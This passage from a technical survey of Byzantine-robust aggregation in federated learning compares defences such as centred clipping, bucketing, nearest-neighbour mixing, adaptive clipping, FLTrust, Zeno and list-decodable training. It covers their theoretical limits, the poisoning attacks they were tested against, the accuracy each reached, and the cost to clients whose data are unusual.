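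The main text gives 5 attackers among the 25 clients in this test, but the appendix gives 11 and a shift of about 1.06 standard deviations. The attack's formula yields roughly that shift for 11 attackers and only 0.25 for 5, so 11 seems more likely.

Another experiment had no attackers. Sixteen clients, each using one image per gradient, trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. The median, the geometric median and Krum discarded the gradients from rare digits as outliers, so they reached at most 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited in this way.

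### Momentum with other rules

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* shows that momentum does not need a special aggregation rule. It proves convergence for six existing rules, including the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a variant of Krum, whenever fewer than half the clients are Byzantine and all draw data from the same distribution. The proof relies on honest clients' momenta moving closer together during training. When Byzantine clients are rare, adding clients improves the guaranteed convergence speed for the trimmed mean but worsens it for Krum and the two medians, which do no averaging of their own.

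The paper's experiments took 7,560 training runs. With 5 of 15 clients Byzantine on MNIST and 5 of 25 on CIFAR-10, the six rules with momentum (β = 0.99) came close, under all four attacks tested, to the accuracy of training without an attack. But comparative gradient elimination, which the theorem does not cover, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum.

The theorem doesn't cover centred clipping either. Setting β = 0.99 protected it against the A Little Is Enough attack but made it much worse against label flipping. In CIFAR-10 tests by Özfatura and colleagues, however, centred clipping with β = 0.99 and τ = 1 kept 85% accuracy against label flipping. The two groups used different networks and settings, which may explain the disagreement.

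### An attack on the reference point

The guess v is public in effect. Every client sees the shared model before and after a step, so anyone who knows the step size can work out the previous aggregate. Özfatura and colleagues used this in an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation. Each Byzantine client sends

v + z · p

where p is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the recent direction of training, and z sets the size of the shift. Since the attackers measure their shift from the same point as the server, a shift no longer than τ passes without any clipping. The poisoned aggregate then becomes the next round's reference point.

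Momentum reduces noise but also makes the direction of training change slowly. A direction at right angles to it changes slowly too, so an attacker's shifts in that direction accumulate over rounds. Honest updates can even look more suspicious than Byzantine ones. With β = 0.9 and τ = 1, the average cosine similarity to the reference point was 0.07 for honest updates and 0.44 for Byzantine ones.

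The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with IID data and 5 Byzantine clients out of 25.

| Rule and attack | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping (τ = 1), A Little Is Enough | 37% | 80% | 85% |
| Centred clipping (τ = 1), new attack | 23% | 46% | 49% |
| Geometric median, A Little Is Enough | 32% | 32% | 72% |
| Geometric median, new attack | 38% | 43% | 53% |
| Trimmed mean, A Little Is Enough | 50% | 72% | 83% |
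| Trimmed mean, new attack | 61% | 62% | 66% |

Momentum improved nearly every result, but under the new attack all three rules still stayed far below the roughly 85% they can reach. The trimmed mean, which has no reference point to exploit, did best. With only one Byzantine client, centred clipping fell to 60% without momentum but stayed at 85% with momentum (β = 0.9).

The attackers in these tests could compute every honest update, but a version of the attack that used only the server's broadcasts was also quite effective.

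As a remedy, Özfatura and colleagues proposed sequential centred clipping. The server divides clients into small random groups, clips one group's average at a time, and moves the reference point after each group, so attackers cannot predict where it will be. They report nearly full accuracy with β = 0.9, but none of the attacks they tried targeted the moving reference point.

### Keeping a record of each client

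A server can also keep its own history and use it to expel clients, as FLDetector does. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), FLDetector predicts each client's model from historical models and flags the client if the predicted and actual models differ significantly over several rounds.

An honest client's gradients are predictable because they change smoothly as the model changes. The next gradient should be roughly the last one plus the curvature of the client's loss times the change in the model. Invented updates need not follow this relation, but an attacker who pushes the model steadily in one direction, as PoisonedFL does, may also be easy to predict.

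Any such method must store at least one past update from each client, some past versions of the shared model and a running tally of mismatches. For a model with a million parameters stored at four bytes each, one update per client takes up 400 megabytes for 100 organisations and 4 terabytes for a million phones.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients on non-IID data, even though it compares each client with its own past updates, which should help when clients' data differ.

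Removing clients based on their history also comes too late to stop their first bad update. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this on Safeguard, another defence that works this way. Four of ten clients sent enormous random vectors, starting in the first round in one test and in round 2,000 in another. Safeguard filtered each round using information from the round before, so it applied the bad updates once before removing the senders, and the model never recovered. Centred clipping withstood the same attack even without momentum.

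### Clients that seldom return

Client momentum, like a server's records, loses its value if clients rarely come back. A phone that takes part once starts its running average at zero and sends (1 − β)g, which is its gradient scaled down, with just as much noise relative to its length. Momentum can also cause problems when Byzantine clients become honest, because *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) points out that their earlier misbehaviour can still contaminate what they compute. That paper therefore uses a method whose history window grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

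Random client selection can also give attackers a temporary majority. If 5 of 25 clients are Byzantine and the server picks each client with 10% probability, Byzantine clients outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds. No rule that uses only the current round's updates can defend against them in those rounds.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, addressed this with a method called DeMoA, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. The server stores the latest momentum of every client and applies a robust rule to all n of them, including those it did not pick. The Byzantine share therefore stays at 20% in every round. If p is the chance of being picked and α the weight of a new gradient, the stored vector changes as follows:

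- for a client picked this round, m ← (1 − αp) · m + α · g
- for any other client, m ← (1 − αp) · m

The same fading factor applies in both cases, which avoids extra variance from the random selection.

In the CIFAR-10 tests with the 25 clients above, centred clipping applied only to the selected clients collapsed during the first pass through the data, with or without momentum. DeMoA had the highest final accuracy in most settings, though it did poorly with some other aggregation rules. An earlier method by Malinovsky and colleagues also tolerates rounds with a Byzantine majority, but its proof requires large batches or full gradients, and a version adapted for deep learning was less accurate than DeMoA.

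The proof for DeMoA covers far fewer attackers than the experiments. In Otsuka and colleagues' example with low participation, it holds for a Byzantine share of up to about 0.2%, a hundredth of the 20% they tested. They leave attacks designed against stored momentum to future work.

DeMoA suits a fixed group of clients that miss some rounds, but it offers much less to a large cross-device federation. If a server picks 50 devices per round from a million and trains for 10,000 rounds, it makes 500,000 selections, an average of 0.5 per device. Most of the stored vectors would still be zero when training ended.

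## Why are differences between honest clients' data the hardest case?

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and two of them treat all the patients who have a certain rare disease. Only those two hospitals' updates push the model towards recognising it. Now suppose that no hospital has such patients, and that two attackers have invented the records and computed their updates from them. The server receives the same ten updates in both cases. It should use the two unusual updates in the first case and ignore them in the second, but an aggregation rule based only on the updates must produce the same result both times.

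*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) turned this argument into a lower bound on error. In a simple example, the model has a single parameter x, eight hospitals send the gradient x, and two send x − 5. If all ten are honest, the average gradient is x − 1 and the best model is x = 1, but if the two are attackers, the best model is x = 0. Any value the server chooses is at least 0.5 away from the right one in one of the two cases.

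Memory solved a similar problem with 200 clients because the unusual gradients there came from different honest clients in different rounds. Here the same two clients send x − 5 in every round, whether they are specialists or attackers, so the server cannot use their past behaviour to tell which they are. The theorem holds even if the algorithm can see each client's entire loss function. Sharing the raw data would not help either, since attackers can invent data.

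Let δ be the Byzantine share of the clients and ζ² a bound on the variance of the honest clients' gradients. For any algorithm there is a training problem on which the squared gradient at the final model is at least

δζ²/4

For the ten hospitals the variance is 4, so the formula gives 0.2, while the true minimum is 0.25. Larger batches and more rounds reduce sampling noise but not this error.

### A limit below one half

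The convergence theorem for robust rules assumes that the variance of honest gradients stays below some G² at every possible model. Even simple problems violate this. Suppose two honest clients fit a straight line. One has the gradient θ, and the other's gradient is always 0 because its data contain no information about θ. The variance of their gradients is θ²/4, which has no upper limit.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore used a looser condition, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which was already common in work on federated learning without attackers. If gᵢ is the gradient of honest client i and ḡ the honest average, it requires at every model that

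average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖²

G limits the disagreement that remains at the optimum, where the average gradient ḡ is zero. B limits how fast the disagreement grows as ḡ gets longer. In the straight-line example, ḡ is θ/2, so G = 0 and B = 1.

Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on its error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

This threshold is the breakdown point. It is one half when B = 0 and one third when B = 1. Below it, the squared gradient that an algorithm can guarantee is still at least

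(1/4) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

For 20 clients the two formulas give the following.

| B | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine clients out of 20 | Lowest squared gradient with 3 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.05 G² |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.07 G² |
| 2 | 1/6 | 3 | 0.38 G² |
| 3 | 1/11 | 1 | no guarantee possible |

A stripped-down version of the proof needs only three clients, one of them Byzantine. They send θ − z, 0 and θ. If the third client is the attacker, the best model is θ = z, and if the first is, the best model is θ = 0. Either honest pair satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1, however large z is, so the possible error has no limit. The middle client is honest in both cases, but its data have no bearing on θ and it cannot break the tie. (The median of the three gradients is zero anywhere between 0 and z, so a server using it would never move the model at all.)

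Honest clients form a majority here, but only some have data that matter for the parameter in dispute. I think this best explains why B lowers the limit.

An operator cannot read the breakdown point directly from a federation's data, because the same data fit many pairs of G and B. Over a limited range of models, a larger G always allows a smaller B. For convex losses, the paper gives a formula for a valid B, based on the ratio of the largest curvature of any client's loss to the smallest curvature of the average loss. The formula never gives a B below 1, and a ratio of 5 gives B = 3.

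The paper also proves a nearly matching upper bound. For a rule with robustness coefficient κ, the average squared gradient over many rounds is at most κG²/(1 − κB²), provided κB² is below 1. The best conceivable κ would make the two limits on f/n equal, but the paper identifies no rule that attains it. For the trimmed mean with 4 Byzantine clients out of 20, the known bound on κ is 2.7, so the guarantee holds only if B is below about 0.6.

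In an experiment, ten honest clients each held images of a single MNIST digit, and between one and nine Byzantine clients reversed the sign of their gradients. The trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, even with nearest-neighbour mixing, a repair described below. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to a B of about 1.4. The experiment tested only four rules against one attack, so it can't show that every algorithm would fail there.

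### Accuracy lost without an attacker, and to a copycat

Krum and the two medians discarded rare digits in an earlier test with no attackers, where each client computed its gradient from a single image. Karimireddy and colleagues found that on heterogeneous data the same failure occurs with larger batches. They took a similarly imbalanced version of MNIST, sorted the images by digit and divided them equally, in that order, among 24 clients. By my arithmetic, about 21 clients held only the three most common digits, and the other three or so held all the images of the other seven digits.

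When the same images were shuffled, Krum, the median and the geometric median scored between 97% and 99%. When the images were sorted, they scored between 80% and 90%, while plain averaging stayed at 98.8%. Larger batches would not have helped, because a client that has only images of zeros computes its gradient from zeros at any batch size.

The mimic attack creates a similar imbalance on purpose. In every round, all the Byzantine clients send copies of the same honest client's update. No filter can tell the copies from the original by their content, because they are identical to a genuine update. To choose a target, the attackers watch the honest updates for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which those updates vary most, and pick a client whose updates lie far out in that direction.

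The mimic test used 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine. All digits were equally common overall, but they were sorted so that each honest client held only one or two. The five Byzantine clients all copy one honest client, so six of the 25 updates are identical. Plain averaging then gives that client's update a weight of 24% instead of the proper 5%, which is bad but tolerable. Krum is much more vulnerable, because each of the six identical updates has five neighbours at distance zero.

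The table gives accuracy on the sorted data, with and without bucketing, the first of the two main repairs.

| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

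On shuffled data the mimic attack had little effect, and every rule scored above 90%. Centred clipping did well throughout, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use. But these tests used a clipping radius of 10, which may have been large enough to make the rule behave much like plain averaging, and plain averaging also withstands this attack.

### Averaging random groups first

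Bucketing adds a step before any existing rule:

1. Shuffle the n updates at random.
2. Divide them into groups of s.
3. Average each group.
4. Apply the robust rule to the group averages.

A group average blends several clients' data, so the averages resemble one another more than the original updates do. The expected squared distance between the averages of two groups without attackers falls by a factor of s, the group size. But as with the batches of clients described earlier, one attacker contaminates a whole group. If 5 of 25 clients are Byzantine, pairing the clients gives 13 groups (12 pairs and one client alone). Up to 5 of these contain an attacker, so the contaminated share can rise from 20% to 38%. Groups of three would give 9 groups, and the attackers could contaminate a majority of them.

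With a suitable group size s, Krum and the geometric median reach an expected squared error of the order of δρ², where ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest updates. This order is the best possible, and the error is zero when there are no attackers. The bound proved for the coordinate-wise median is larger by a factor of d. For Krum, the proof requires fewer than a quarter of the groups to be contaminated, so when 20% of clients are Byzantine it covers only groups of one, meaning no grouping. The experiments used pairs anyway, and Krum gained 16 points against the mimic attack.

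Karimireddy and colleagues also identified a case in which their lower bound does not rule out reaching the optimum. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all honest gradients vanish at the optimum and G is zero. Training can then reach the optimum despite attackers, provided that B² < 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant of the rule. This condition is severe. For the geometric median with bucketing, the proof gives a c of at least 16, so with 10% Byzantine clients B must be below about 0.1. Widening the network reduced B² in their experiments, so large models probably ease the problem, even if the theorem covers few of them.

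### Averaging each update with its neighbours

The guarantee for bucketing holds on average over the random shuffles, but an unlucky shuffle can spread the attackers across many groups. Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing in *Fixing by Mixing* to remove this element of chance. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule to the n averages.

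In the seven-client example, the honest values are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two attackers send −10. The five values nearest to each honest value, counting itself, are the honest ones, so mixing replaces each honest value with their average, 1.02. Each −10 becomes −3.48. The median after mixing is 1.02, compared with 0.90 without it. But mixing does not always help. If the two attackers copy the 0.7 instead, the median after mixing is 0.80 or 0.88, depending on how the server breaks a tie. Both are further from 1.02 than the plain median, which is still 0.90.

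The guarantee is that a rule with coefficient κ has, after mixing, a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

With one attacker among 20 clients, the bound for the median falls from about 4.5 to 2.3. With four attackers, the formula gives about 16, worse than the median's own bound of 7.1, so the constants are too loose to explain any benefit at that level. Computation per round grows with n²d, as it does for Krum.

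The benefit appears larger in the experiments than in the formula. The experiments used MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, and tested five attacks, including the mimic attack. To make the data heterogeneous, each digit's images were divided among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1, where a smaller α makes the shares more uneven. The table gives each method's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most, compared with 98% for training without attackers.

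| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing was not the best choice against every attack. Under A Little Is Enough, the geometric median scored 92% alone, 81% with mixing and 40% with bucketing. With the same rule, bucketing beat mixing against flipped labels or reversed gradients. But a server can't choose the attack, so comparing worst cases is fairer. These figures also overstate every method's performance, since each is the highest test accuracy at any point in training. Bucketing also scored poorly in the later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

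### Clipping with a threshold that adapts

Researchers who tested robust rules had often clipped long updates first, without much explanation. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues showed in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (2024) that clipping at a fixed threshold C breaks the formal guarantee. Suppose all honest clients send the same vector, longer than C. Their variance is zero, so a robust rule must return that vector exactly, but it cannot because clipping has shortened every honest copy. In tests with 3 Byzantine clients and 10 honest ones, a fixed threshold helped against reversed gradients but failed completely against flipped labels.

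Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), sets the threshold from the updates themselves. The server sorts the updates by length, computes

k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down,

and shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next longest. With 20 clients and f = 4, it shortens the six longest to the length of the seventh. The method needs no setting other than f.

The table below again shows accuracy under the worst of five attacks, this time on CIFAR-10 with one Byzantine client among 17. Every rule in the table also uses nearest-neighbour mixing. Training without the attacker reached 76.5% accuracy at α = 0.2 and 70% at α = 0.075.

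| Rule, with mixing | α = 0.2 | α = 0.2, ARC | α = 0.075 | α = 0.075, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

One attacker among 17 clients was enough to severely degrade the performance of methods whose worst-case guarantees have the best possible order. Clipping restored most of the lost performance, but it worsens the coefficient in the proven guarantee by up to a factor of three.

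With ARC, the aggregate is never longer than the longest honest update, so attackers cannot move the model far from its starting point in a single step. The lower bound depends on problems in which the honest optimum may be arbitrarily far from that point. In the three-client example, the first client's gradient at θ = 0 is −z. If training starts there and the initial honest gradients are short, z must be small, which limits the damage.

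Allouah and colleagues prove that, with bounded initial gradients, ARC can beat the general lower bound when f/n is close to the breakdown point. With B = 1, the constants in their main theorem require f/n to be so close that they rule out any federation with 2,560 clients or fewer. The experiments support the explanation better than the theorem does. When they multiplied the initial parameters by five, ARC's advantage disappeared and accuracy fell to about 10%, but training without attackers did just as badly from that start.

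### Learning the weights, or correcting the direction

Most robust rules that filter clients give equal weight to those that remain. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves some labels under-represented, because the remaining clients may not hold a balanced set of examples. Its method, FedLAW, chooses a weight wᵢ for each client by minimising the weighted loss over both the model and the weights. The weights must sum to 1, none can exceed a cap t, and at most s can be above zero.

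Each training step takes two exchanges with the clients. The server first collects gradients gᵢ and computes a trial model using the current weights. The clients then report their losses ℓᵢ and gradients at the trial model. If g̃ is the weighted average of these new gradients, the server computes

hᵢ = wᵢ + αβ · ⟨gᵢ, g̃⟩ − β · ℓᵢ

where α and β are step sizes. It keeps the s clients with the largest hᵢ and adjusts their values to satisfy the constraints. A client therefore gains weight when its gradient agrees with the others and its loss is low.

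The tests used 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of clients flipping labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy. Bulyan was next best at 62.2%, but its guarantee ends just below 25% Byzantine clients and so did not apply in this test. When clients' data differed more and the malicious clients reversed their gradients, FedLAW led the next best method by about 3 points. The comparison included bucketing but not nearest-neighbour mixing or ARC.

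I doubt that the method is as fair to unusual clients as its motivation suggests. A hospital with rare cases has a high loss because the model has not yet learned them, and the formula lowers the hospital's weight as a result. An attacker can report a loss of zero to avoid this penalty. The cap t prevents a few clients from taking all the weight, but it doesn't stop the server from giving a client none. The paper treats false losses in a separate theorem, and its main results give overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether rare labels benefit.

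Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, try to keep part of every update. Their method, BR-DRAG, computes a reference direction r from a small trusted dataset on the server, scales each update to the length of r, and turns it towards r:

vᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) · (‖r‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ + λᵢ · r, with λᵢ = c · (1 − cosine of the angle between gᵢ and r)

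With c = 0.5, an update at right angles to r keeps half its own direction, and an update exactly opposed to r becomes r. FLTrust, which also uses trusted data, would give both zero weight. An honest client with unusual data therefore keeps some influence, but so does an attacker whose update is at the same angle. The convergence proof allows any share of attackers but assumes that honest updates agree with r on balance, which may not hold when honest clients' data differ.

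### Who pays for the filtering

The loss in accuracy falls on the clients whose data are least like everyone else's. In the imbalanced MNIST test, Karimireddy and colleagues attribute the low scores to models that had learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images had the same imbalance as the training images, so a model that never recognised seven of the ten digits could still score 87.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, it would score 30%. The three or so clients that held those seven digits took full part in training but received a model that was useless for their own data.

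The theoretical guarantees don't reflect this any more than the accuracy figure does, because they concern the average over honest clients. Suppose the ten hospitals are all honest and the server settles on x = 0, the best model for the majority. The gradient is zero for eight hospitals and has length 5 for each of the two that treat the rare disease, but the average gradient has length 1, which looks like a modest error.

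Bucketing and mixing reduce this harm by blending unusual updates with others before the rule can discard them. In the imbalanced test, bucketing raised the median's score from 80% to 96%. Neither method can eliminate the harm while the server allows for attackers it can't identify. If an operator sets f = 2, the rule may discard the updates from any two clients, even if they are the only two hospitals that treat a disease.

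## What changes if the server holds data it trusts, or honest clients are a minority?

Robust rules need an honest majority because the server has only the updates to go by. In the earlier case where ten clients send 0 and ten send 1, a server with a few trusted examples of its own could break the tie. If those examples give a gradient of 0.1, the clients that sent 0 are probably the honest ones, even if only three sent 0 and seventeen sent 1. Trusted data could also settle the case of the ten hospitals, as long as the server's examples show whether the rare disease is real.

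Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied "semi-verified" learning, in which a learner receives many data points, of which only a fraction α are genuine, plus a few that somebody has checked. When α is one half, the fake and genuine points can support different answers equally well, so the learner may be unable to settle on one. It can often narrow the possibilities to a short list, though, because fake points near the genuine ones do little harm and those far away form a separate cluster. Roughly log m checked points are then enough to choose among m candidates, so a trusted set can be useful even if it is much too small to train a model.

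### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small clean dataset, which they call the root dataset. In each round the server works in five steps:

1. Compute its own update g₀ from the root dataset, by the same procedure as the clients.
2. For each client's update gᵢ, compute cᵢ, the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀.
3. Set the client's trust score to cᵢ, or to zero if cᵢ is negative.
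4. Rescale every update to the length of g₀.
5. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

As a formula,

F = Σᵢ max(0, cᵢ) · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ max(0, cᵢ)

Suppose the server's own update is (1, 0) and two of the three clients are Byzantine.

| Client | Update sent | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
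| Reversed | (−8, −6) | −0.8 | 0 | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| Nearly perpendicular | (1, −10) | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.1, −1.0) |

The weighted average is about (0.72, 0.42), which is within 7 degrees of the honest update's direction. Plain averaging gives (−1.8, −4.9).

The formula explains why FLTrust can cope with a large majority of attackers. The aggregate moves a distance of ‖g₀‖ · Σcᵢ²/Σcᵢ along g₀, summed over the clients with positive scores. This distance can't be negative, and an attacker with a small cosine has little weight. If all honest clients have the same cosine and attackers outnumber them nine to one, the attackers can reduce the distance to about 48% of its normal value, but no lower. They are much less constrained in directions perpendicular to g₀.

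Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, usually with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 root examples drawn at random from the same pool as the clients' data. They also built an adaptive attack by applying the optimisation framework of Fang and colleagues to FLTrust's formula. The attacker in this case sees every honest update and the server's update. The table gives the highest test error that any of the untargeted attacks caused. The data in all four tests were moderately heterogeneous. CH-MNIST is a set of tissue images.

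| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4% | 6% | 23% | 90% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 14% | 34% | 27% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 20% | 72% | 82% | 90% |
| CH-MNIST | 10% | 13% | 55% | 47% | 95% |

On MNIST, a model trained on the 100 root examples alone had an error of 21%, so the clients contributed most of what the model learned. Both the zeroing and the rescaling were necessary. When the server kept negative scores, error rose to 28% without an attack and to about 90% with one. When it skipped the rescaling, an attack that multiplied its updates by a large factor raised error to 94%.

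The highest share of attackers tested was 95%, also on MNIST. Cao and colleagues report that error stayed close to the attack-free level with up to 90% of clients malicious. But across all six datasets, they put the tolerable share under the adaptive attack at about 40% to 60%.

They also prove a bound on the final model's distance from the optimum for any number of malicious clients, but it is weak evidence of robustness. It assumes a strongly convex loss and IID data, and the remaining error grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples, which is about 55 for 300,000 parameters and 100 examples. One step of the proof also allows the aggregate to differ from the true gradient by twice that gradient's length, even if the server's own gradient is exact, and an error that large could reverse the update.

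### Testing updates on held-out data

The server can also use its data to try out each update and see whether the loss falls. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score an update u by

score(u) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where ℓ is the loss on a few held-out examples, x the current model, γ the step size and ρ a small penalty on long updates. The server discards the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. It draws new examples each round after the updates have arrived, so attackers can't tailor their updates to them.

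The guarantee comes from the ranking. If 12 of 20 clients are Byzantine and b = 12, the server keeps the eight highest-scoring updates. The best of these scores at least as well as the best honest update, the second best at least as well as the second-best honest update, and so on. Byzantine updates can therefore fill all eight places only if they lower the held-out loss about as much as the eight honest updates would.

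Xie and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10, using only four held-out images per round. When the 12 Byzantine clients sent identical reversed gradients, Zeno was the only rule tested that did not diverge, but the attackers did not adapt to its score. Zeno also needs b to be at least the number of Byzantine clients. It can tolerate all but one client being Byzantine, but only by keeping a single update, which loses the benefit of averaging.

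*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to choose b. The server ranks the clients' models by their loss on its trusted data and starts with the best one. It then averages in the next best models, one at a time, until an addition fails to lower the loss. On the trusted data, the resulting model is at least as good as any single client's model, including those of the honest clients.

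The tests used ten clients. The server held half of each dataset's test images, which came to 5,000, or 50 times the size of FLTrust's root dataset. The table gives accuracy averaged over the rounds after the attack began. A smaller Dirichlet parameter α means more uneven data.

| Dataset | FedGreed, no attack | FedGreed, 8 of 10 flip labels | FedGreed, 3 of 10 add noise | Multi-Krum, 3 of 10 add noise |
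|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, α = 1 | 88% | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST, α = 0.1 | 83% | 52% | 19% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 1 | 65% | 52% | 63% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 51% | 17% | 10% | 24% |

With moderately uneven data, FedGreed withstood label flipping by 80% of clients, while Multi-Krum's accuracy fell to 6% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on Fashion-MNIST. With very uneven data, FedGreed failed when three clients sent random noise. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a client holding only a few classes produces a model that does badly on the server's balanced data, so its loss can look much like an attacker's. Doing at least as well as the best single client is then of little use. None of the attacks tested was designed to defeat the ranking.

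Other recent methods use trusted data in similar ways. *Bant* (2025) weights each client by how much its gradient lowers the loss on a trial set. It assumes at least one honest client and similar data across clients. *FedGuard* (2025) is designed for settings where most clients are malicious and data are highly heterogeneous, and it reports needing less trusted data than earlier methods.

### What the clean data must be like

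FLTrust's error on MNIST fell only slightly as the root dataset grew from 100 to 500 examples. Class balance mattered much more than size. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 root examples from a single class. Each cell gives the test error without an attack, then under the adaptive attack with 20% of clients malicious.

| Share from one class | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
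|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5%, 6% | 11%, 14% | 18%, 20% |
| 40% | 6%, 8% | 12%, 16% | 18%, 27% |
| 60% | 8%, 13% | 15%, 90% | 21%, 68% |
| 80% | 11%, 90% | 16%, 90% | 90%, 90% |

As the bias grows, the defence can fail well before attack-free accuracy does. With 60% of the Fashion-MNIST examples from one class, the model's error was a tolerable 15% without an attack, but under attack the model did no better than guessing. An operator who never tested the model under attack would probably not notice the problem.

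A balanced root dataset can still represent some clients poorly. If it contains no patients with the rare disease, the two specialist hospitals' updates may be nearly perpendicular to the server's and get almost no weight. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) moves trust scoring to intermediate machines, each of which serves a group of clients with similar data. Each group's reference then fits its clients better, but someone presumably has to find clean data for every group.

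### Staying inside the permitted angle

An attacker who knows about FLTrust can keep its update at a smaller angle to the server's. In the three-client example, the nearly perpendicular update got a trust score of only 0.1 and reduced the honest client's sideways movement from 0.6 to 0.42. If that attacker sends (1, −1) instead, at 45 degrees to the server's update, its score rises to 0.71. The aggregate becomes about (0.76, −0.01), so one attacker has cancelled the sideways part of the honest update, which holds the information missing from the server's own update.

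The cosine measures only one direction, and a model with a million parameters has 999,999 others at right angles to it. Wang, Hu and Zou (2023), in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, point out that very different models can have the same cosine, length or distance from a reference. Their attack searches for the update that differs most from the honest one while still passing the server's test. To defend against this, they suggest comparing a random subset of the parameters each round, so that attackers don't know which ones will be compared.

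In *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024), the measured cosine similarity between the disguised updates and FLTrust's reference stayed positive throughout training. Some disguised updates were closer to the reference than honest updates were, so FLTrust gave them more weight. Cao and colleagues had acknowledged that attacks stronger than their own adaptive one might exist.

### Where the clean data would come from

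For some tasks, a clean dataset is cheap to collect. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to produce one for next-word prediction, and a company can pay people to label a hundred digits for digit recognition. But an insider could poison the dataset, and FLTrust may not be robust to that.

Trusted data is harder to obtain in a federation of hospitals, which exists so that patients' records can stay where they are. The coordinator may have no records at all. One hospital could offer its own data as the reference, but then everyone would have to trust that hospital, and its patients' data would determine which updates looked normal. Liu, Shan and colleagues raise the privacy objection in *LiD-FL* (2025) and add that a representative dataset may be hard to gather anyway.

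### Keeping several models

Their alternative is list-decodable learning, in which the server keeps a list of q models and guarantees only that at least one is good. Each round of LiD-FL has four steps:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random, and the client trains the model on its own data.
2. The server adds the result to the list, which now holds q + 1 models.
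3. Every client receives the whole list and votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

If γ is the honest share of the clients, q must be at least 1/γ, rounded down. The tests had 35 clients. With 60% of them Byzantine, 14 are honest and q can be 2. The 35 votes are then split among three models, so the one with the fewest gets at most 11. A model that all 14 honest clients vote for is therefore safe. When training ends, each client uses its own data to pick a model from the list, so the server never has to identify the good one.

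This approach slows training, because a round improves the best model only if the server happens to pick both that model and an honest client. With the shortest permitted list of models, the chance is 20% when 60% of clients are Byzantine, and 4% when 80% are. Every client must also download the entire list each round.

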